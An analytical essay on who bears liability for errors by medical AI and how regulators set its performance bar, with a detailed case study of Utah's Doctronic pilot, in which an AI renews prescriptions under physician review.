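The Axios report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* concerns this situation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the research, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether participants heard about an AI system, what it had found, and how often it was wrong. The table gives the results for the brain bleed case.

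| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. According to Bettelheim, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the lung cancer.

It is partly reasonable to blame the doctor more when the AI was right, because the doctor dismissed a correct warning. But jurors hear only about the warnings that turned out to be right. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 10 of them show a bleed. A radiologist dismisses 92 of the flags, correctly in 90 cases and wrongly in 2. Only those 2 can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed, and a juror who doesn't know about the other 90 may think the radiologist ignored a reliable machine. Telling jurors the AI's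 error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

This adds to the drawbacks of demanding very high sensitivity. A tool set to miss almost nothing raises many false alarms, and each one forces the doctor to choose between an unnecessary test and a legal risk. Bernstein worries that doctors will order the test. If they do, a hospital that relies on their review to catch false alarms will get less protection than it expects.

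Reading each scan twice might reduce radiologists' liability. In a follow-up experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading helped the radiologist's defence but not the patient. In practice, a second reading would sometimes catch the bleed, but it takes time that radiologists may not have.

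All of this evidence comes from people reading short written scenarios, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating as a jury. There are few real cases to compare it with. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

### Who the AMA thinks should pay

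The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that the law puts too much of the risk on doctors. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health organisations. Vaidya reports that the AMA did this because it thinks physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harmful errors that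 result.

The best argument for holding developers liable is that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm. The AMA gives the example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. Contracts can currently shift liability away from developers. In a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final decisions to doctors.

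The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its position is also hard to reconcile with its insistence that physicians oversee these tools. If a doctor's review is supposed to make a tool safer, the doctor should have some legal responsibility for doing it properly. A law could protect a doctor who couldn't have known that the laboratory results were incomplete without protecting one who approved a dose that any competent doctor would have questioned.

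### When a doctor must use AI

Some scholars argue that once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. Working mainly from English law, Berz (2026) disagrees in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. So doctors can't defend an outdated practice merely by showing that their colleagues follow it. English courts have already questioned doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology when the chance of serious harm was small.

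Berz sets two conditions for a duty to use AI. The institution must endorse the system, and the doctor must have enough information to judge when to rely on it. The doctor needs some of that information before the hospital adopts the system, and help interpreting individual results afterwards. Berz is partly concerned that a tool that performs better on average may be systematically worse for a minority of patients. A doctor who knows this can decide when to disregard the tool.

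The first condition seems right to me, since individual doctors can't validate software themselves. The second depends on what counts as enough information. If it means an explanation of how a neural network reached each result, few tools would qualify, and language models' explanations of their own results may be wrong. Knowing how the tool performed on similar patients would often be more useful.

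Berz also says courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to keep records of what their AI recommends, since a hospital that deleted them could find it harder to defend itself. English judges also treat NICE guidelines as strong evidence of reasonable practice and expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why. If NICE told hospitals to use a particular AI tool, a doctor who ignored it would need a good explanation.

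### What regulators require

Regulators decide whether an AI tool can be sold, but no court makes a similar decision about a doctor's judgement. The table gives my reading of the position in December 2026.

| | Usual comparison | Bar compared with a doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| US: AI device | An earlier device | Higher for evidence, no general rule on error rates |
| US: exempt decision-support software | None | Lower for the software, because a doctor must decide |
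| EU: AI device | The state of the art in medicine | Higher for evidence and liability, with extra duties to come |
| UK: AI device | Depends on the device's risk class | Higher for evidence, but sometimes only slightly |

#### The United States

Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, where they are compared with an earlier product, and nobody has to show that either product is as good as a doctor. If the earlier product was better than doctors, the new one probably is too, but if nobody compared the earlier product with doctors, clearance doesn't show how the new one compares with them.

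Under the De Novo and premarket approval routes, the FDA judges safety more directly and can set a demanding target, as it did for IDx-DR. No general rule requires AI to outperform doctors, but the software must still meet a higher standard of evidence than an ophthalmologist does.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. A program that reads X-rays is therefore a device, while one that suggests a drug from the patient's notes and cites the guideline may not be. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026.

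Exempt software needs no FDA review, so it faces a lower bar than an AI device or a new doctor, who must pass examinations. Doctors who use the software are supposed to catch its errors, which is reasonable only if they check its recommendations. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may be reluctant to overrule them. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) says that no national policy currently guides the development and adoption of AI that isn't a device.

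The FDA is considering a new framework for generative AI, and the groups affected want different things from it. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring their systems, because it is hard for hospitals to identify flaws in a black box. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. The AMA also wants oversight to depend on risk.

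A few state legislators have considered treating AI as a kind of doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. An AI provider would receive a provisional licence for two years, then a full one once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", so the standard for performance would equal a doctor's. But if the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get its provisional licence on its own sworn statement. No medical board licenses a new doctor that way, so the bill would require less evidence for an AI than for a doctor.

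#### The European Union

In the EU, a manufacturer must show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, given the current state of the art in medicine. Most diagnostic AI is in Class IIa or higher, so an independent certifier known as a notified body must check the evidence. The rules don't require software to outperform a doctor, but if doctors already do the task very well, the manufacturer of a much worse tool would struggle to show that its benefits outweigh its risks.

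The AI Act will add further duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers of such devices will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Doctors don't have to log their reasoning automatically or document what they learned from, so these duties have no close human equivalent, but they don't amount to a lower permitted error rate.

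The act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay to August 2, 2028. With either start date, a device that goes on sale in December 2026 doesn't have to meet them yet.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. A patient injured by a doctor generally has to prove negligence, so the manufacturer faces the stricter rule. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on liability for AI.

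#### The United Kingdom

Britain's device rules are still based on older EU law, which puts some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class. Its manufacturer can declare that it meets the requirements without an independent check. Even this declaration is more than a doctor has to do before taking on a new diagnostic task, but it is weak protection if the software affects serious decisions. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move much of this software into higher classes, where an approved body would have to assess it. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale.

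In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests an equal standard for radiology, under which any tool reporting X-rays without a human should be non-inferior to the Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards. To apply this, the MHRA would have to choose a margin by which a tool could fall short and find out how often radiologists themselves meet those standards. Otherwise it could require software to reach a level that many working radiologists don't.

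## A full example: Utah's automatic prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic, without seeing a doctor. State law normally leaves prescribing to licensed professionals, but a 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular rules while a company tests a product, and the office did this for Doctronic. Renewing a prescription is simpler than diagnosing a disease, but a wrong or late renewal can still injure someone. The state and its medical board disagree about how safe the service must be, largely because they compare it with different things.

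### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, followed by questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if some of the information conflicts, it passes the case to a doctor.

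Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4 and that patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The state says the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, although the claim about laboratory tests is doubtful.

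Doctors check every renewal in the first two phases and only a sample in the third.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts of these phases differ. Medical Economics describes 250 reviewed decisions for each class of drug, which would mean up to 2,250 reviews instead of 250, because the list has nine classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. The agreement names what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures. The office can therefore move the pilot to the next phase without having said what result would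 be good enough.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

Members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 11 of the 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

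The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They said that the AI carries out the kind of assessment the board wants and that a doctor approves every renewal in phase 1. They concluded that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

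That was a reasonable answer in April, but it applies only to phase 1. The pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop approving each renewal, so their approval can't show that the later phases will be safe.

The board's letter describes what a refill should involve but gives no evidence of how often doctors meet that standard. If many doctors approve refills after a quick look, a suspension would send patients back to a process that also falls short of it. The board's complaint that nobody had consulted it was stronger. The state offered to share data on how often doctors agreed with the AI, and later set up a joint working group.

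Public Citizen (2026), a national consumer group, then supported the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### Whether the AI needs the full medical record

Critics also objected that Doctronic renews drugs without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed this objection on May 6 in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

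The office accepts that the record would help but argues that requiring it would hold the AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". Emergency doctors often prescribe without a patient's history. In primary care, a covering doctor may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill using their own records, without asking the prescriber.

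This is the equal-bar argument, but the office concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that a pharmacist can talk to them face to face and may know them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants a renewal, but Doctronic can't. The office also admits that past records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

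The AI compares best with a doctor working through a refill queue, because a doctor who barely looks at the record has little advantage over software that can't see it. But the office says that national data on how closely doctors review each refill are limited, so nobody has measured this comparator properly.

The office considered three options.

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | Main drawback |
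|---|---|---|
| A | Renew only if it can obtain the patient's record or the patient accepts a free telehealth visit | Patients who can't or won't do either lose access |
| B | Recommend both, and record why patients decline | Some renewals go ahead without a record |
| C | Nothing new | The gap in information remains, and nobody learns why |

The office chose B and gave three reasons. The first is that A would add little safety, because the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. The list doesn't support this claim, since it includes metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for thyroid disease and five statins. The office names kidney, thyroid and liver tests as useful information that a record might supply for such drugs. Its first reason also relies on the doctors' review in phase 1, which is temporary.

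Its second reason is that option B would protect patients about as well as other channels do. This claim relies on the comparisons the office had just called incomplete.

The third reason is the best. Option B lets the state study patients whom a stricter rule might exclude and find out what stops them from sharing their records. That justifies a small pilot in which doctors check the results, but not wide use without those checks.

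The office also seems to overstate how much option A would reduce access. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Under option A, those people could still get a renewal through the free telehealth visit, so only those who refused it or couldn't manage it would lose access. The visit wouldn't supply old blood test results, but the doctor could order new tests. A better rule might apply option A to drugs that need tests and option B to the rest. The office took a step towards this by adding rules for particular drugs.

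### Rules for riskier drugs

The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. It would keep apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, under much stricter conditions. Before each refill, Doctronic would have to ask about bleeding, symptoms of a bleed in the brain, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days, and a doctor would review the case twice a year after that. Current laboratory results would have to be on file.

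Doctronic could not renew short courses of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone would need to see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water and salt), the office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

These rules are stricter than those for a pharmacist's emergency refill, and probably stricter than what happens in many refill queues. The higher bar is sensible because wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill. But the rules don't cover similar drugs consistently. The list includes ticagrelor, which also raises the risk of bleeding, but the office names no screening questions for it. It also proposes no blood test for furosemide or torsemide, two other diuretics on the list that can disturb the body's salts. The office would leave fewer gaps if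 it wrote rules for whole classes of drugs.

### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services create no doctor-patient relationship. They also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, even a patient who had a stroke would be entitled to no more than $200 unless they had paid for more than 50 renewals in six months. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals made under the pilot.

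It is unclear how far the company has complied. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes an August 31 article in JAMA Internal Medicine that found the terms still denied the relationship, capped damages and required arbitration. That finding may be based on an older version of the terms.

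The signed agreement holds the AI service to a lower standard of accountability than an ordinary doctor. It releases the AI from the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, which could make it harder for an injured patient to prove what went wrong. The state also promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and federal law remains in force, including any FDA rules that apply.

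Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello points out that courts haven't yet decided whether a company in this position is responsible the way a doctor would be.

### Four comparators, four verdicts

The board and the state would both have a good case if their preferred comparator were the care that patients actually get.

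| Comparator | Its advantage over the AI | Likely verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal review by a doctor | Full record, recent tests and an examination | Less safe, especially for drugs that need tests |
| Rushed refill queue | A record, if the doctor opens it | Possibly safer, because it questions every patient |
| Pharmacist's emergency refill | A conversation, a blood pressure reading and often a known history | Probably less safe for each refill |
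| Missed renewal | None | Safer for most people who still need the drug |

The board described the ideal review. That is the right comparison for a patient whose own doctor sees them regularly and checks their blood tests before renewing a prescription. Such a patient would lose a lot by switching to Doctronic. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello also worries that patients who skip these visits will miss preventive care.

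The claim that Doctronic's AI handles refills as well as the ordinary queue is only a guess until someone tests it, which the state could do fairly cheaply. It could take 500 ordinary refill requests, put the same patients through Doctronic's questions, and have independent clinicians with full records judge both sets of decisions.

A pharmacist's emergency refill in Utah is meant to be temporary and covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then, within limits, renew it again, so a mistake may go uncorrected for longer. The state could reduce this difference by limiting the AI to 30 days for any patient whose record it can't access.

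The case for Doctronic is strongest when the patient would otherwise run out of medicine. The office cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that all of these deaths are preventable and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1% of the US population.

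These figures are a poor guide to what Doctronic can achieve. People who don't take their medicines may also be sicker or poorer than those who do, so the missed doses may not have caused all the deaths. Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, and a $4 chatbot doesn't make the drug cheaper. Some of Doctronic's users would have got the same renewal from their doctor a few days later. About three months into the pilot, the state acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits.

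Suppose that for every 1,000 requests, the AI wrongly renews 15 prescriptions and the refill queue wrongly renews 10, but the AI prevents 50 people from running out of a drug they need. The AI then does less harm overall unless a wrong renewal is more than ten times as harmful as a missed one. Both mistakes can be fatal with a blood thinner but matter little with an allergy pill. The state has not measured how many wrong renewals occur in ordinary care or how many missed ones Doctronic prevents. It could roughly estimate the latter by asking each patient how many days' supply they have left and whether they have tried to reach a doctor.

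### What the 97% means

Doctronic says its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time, with no adverse events. The 97% comes from the first five months of results, published in May, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97% figure counts the cases in which at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate.

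The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. If the second physician had also reviewed the other 91% and questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the renewals. Still, the second physician usually overruled the first, which suggests that many of the doubts came more from differences between doctors than from mistakes by the AI. The state told the board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

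The 97% also leaves out the 28% of cases in which the AI did not recommend renewal. Physicians agreed with the AI in 69% of these and thought it too cautious in 31%. If those shares apply to all such cases, the first reviewer's agreement with the AI across all cases was

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. Most patients would rather have software that errs on the side of caution. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs. Retuning would probably let through more unsafe renewals along with the safe ones, so results from the cautious version wouldn't show that the new one is safe.

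On October 22, the Utah public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the May results. The two percentages may count different things, since a request can also fail because the software can't read a label or the patient gives up. Either way, the low completion rate means the pilot has done less for access than its approval rate suggests.

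In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If physicians reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, that is more than 2% of them. This is compatible with the company's claim of 97% agreement, which leaves 3% of renewals that neither physician approved. Earlier in the pilot, the state reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in such disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. The state also reported that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but it thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

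It may also be that none of the 13 patients came to harm, since people often take a risky prescription without being hurt. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm "of which Participant becomes aware". If a diuretic that Doctronic renewed damages a patient's kidneys over several months, the hospital that treats the patient may never tell the company.

### Why agreement with doctors is a weak test

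Agreement with doctors shows that a tool makes the same decisions they do, which is useful only if the doctors are right. Suppose 100 patients ask to renew a diuretic prescription, and blood tests would show that 10 of them should stop taking the drug, but nobody has done the tests. The AI renews all 100 prescriptions and the reviewing doctors approve them, so agreement is 100% although 10 renewals are wrong. A better system that got the test results and refused those 10 would agree with the doctors only 90% of the time.

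Something like this could happen in Utah, because Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Reviewers who see only the same data can't catch mistakes caused by missing information either. They may also defer to the AI's recommendation, and they work for the company that needs the pilot to succeed.

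High agreement is easy to achieve when most requests are routine. In the May results, the first reviewers would have renewed 91% of the cases the AI approved and 31% of those it didn't, or about 74% of all cases. A program that approved every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's 85% is about 11 percentage points higher, a much smaller margin than you would expect from the 97% figure.

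Judging a tool by how often it agrees with doctors can also make it look worse than it is, because the tool's answer is sometimes the better one when they disagree. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Experts who reviewed the mismatches thought the AI had done better in 36.1% of them. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and it tested diagnosis instead of renewals, so it provides little evidence about whether Doctronic renews prescriptions safely.

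The state has now asked ten volunteer clinicians to review Doctronic's data, which partly addresses Mello's complaint in March that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The clinicians could do more than measure agreement if they had each patient's full record and also judged ordinary refills.

### How much 250 reviews can prove

Suppose doctors find no serious errors among the first 250 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If Doctronic later renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, that rate would mean 1,200 serious errors a year. If doctors also found no serious errors among the next 1,000 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 240 errors a year.

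The limits are much looser for each class of drug. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the nine classes on the list, there would be about 28 in each, and the rate of serious error in any one class could be as high as 10%. The class that includes blood thinners has only five drugs, so it might have even fewer patients. This is a good reason to require 250 reviews in each class, which is how Medical Economics describes the rule. Under that version, if only completed renewals count, at most two classes can have reached 250 by September.

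Phase 3 would provide very little protection at the pilot's present size. The AI has completed fewer than 67 renewals a month, so reviewers checking 5–10% of them would see about three to seven. If one renewal in 100 was a serious error, they would find one every 15 to 30 months on average. Until many more people use the service, a fixed minimum, such as 100 reviews a month or every renewal if there are fewer, would work better than a percentage.

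The pilot is also far too small to compare injuries. The example trial for rare harms described earlier needed about 126,000 patients, which would take about 40 years at the rate Utah's patients have been making requests. The state will have to judge Doctronic mainly on the quality of its decisions, so it is more important that reviewers can see the full record.

### Whether doctors should stop approving renewals

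Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. On November 19, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients.

Utah was right not to suspend the pilot while a doctor was still approving every renewal, because patients had both the AI's questions and a doctor's check. The published results are too weak to justify removing that check for every drug on the list. For low-risk drugs that need no tests, such as allergy pills, the state could reasonably switch to reviewing renewals after they are issued, once independent clinicians have confirmed that the AI does no worse than an ordinary refill queue. For blood thinners, diuretics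 and other drugs that need tests, a doctor should keep approving each renewal until the AI can see the test results.

The state has meanwhile widened the experiment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI now have pilots too, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. This time the board can ask for a comparator and a pass mark before any patient uses the proposed services.
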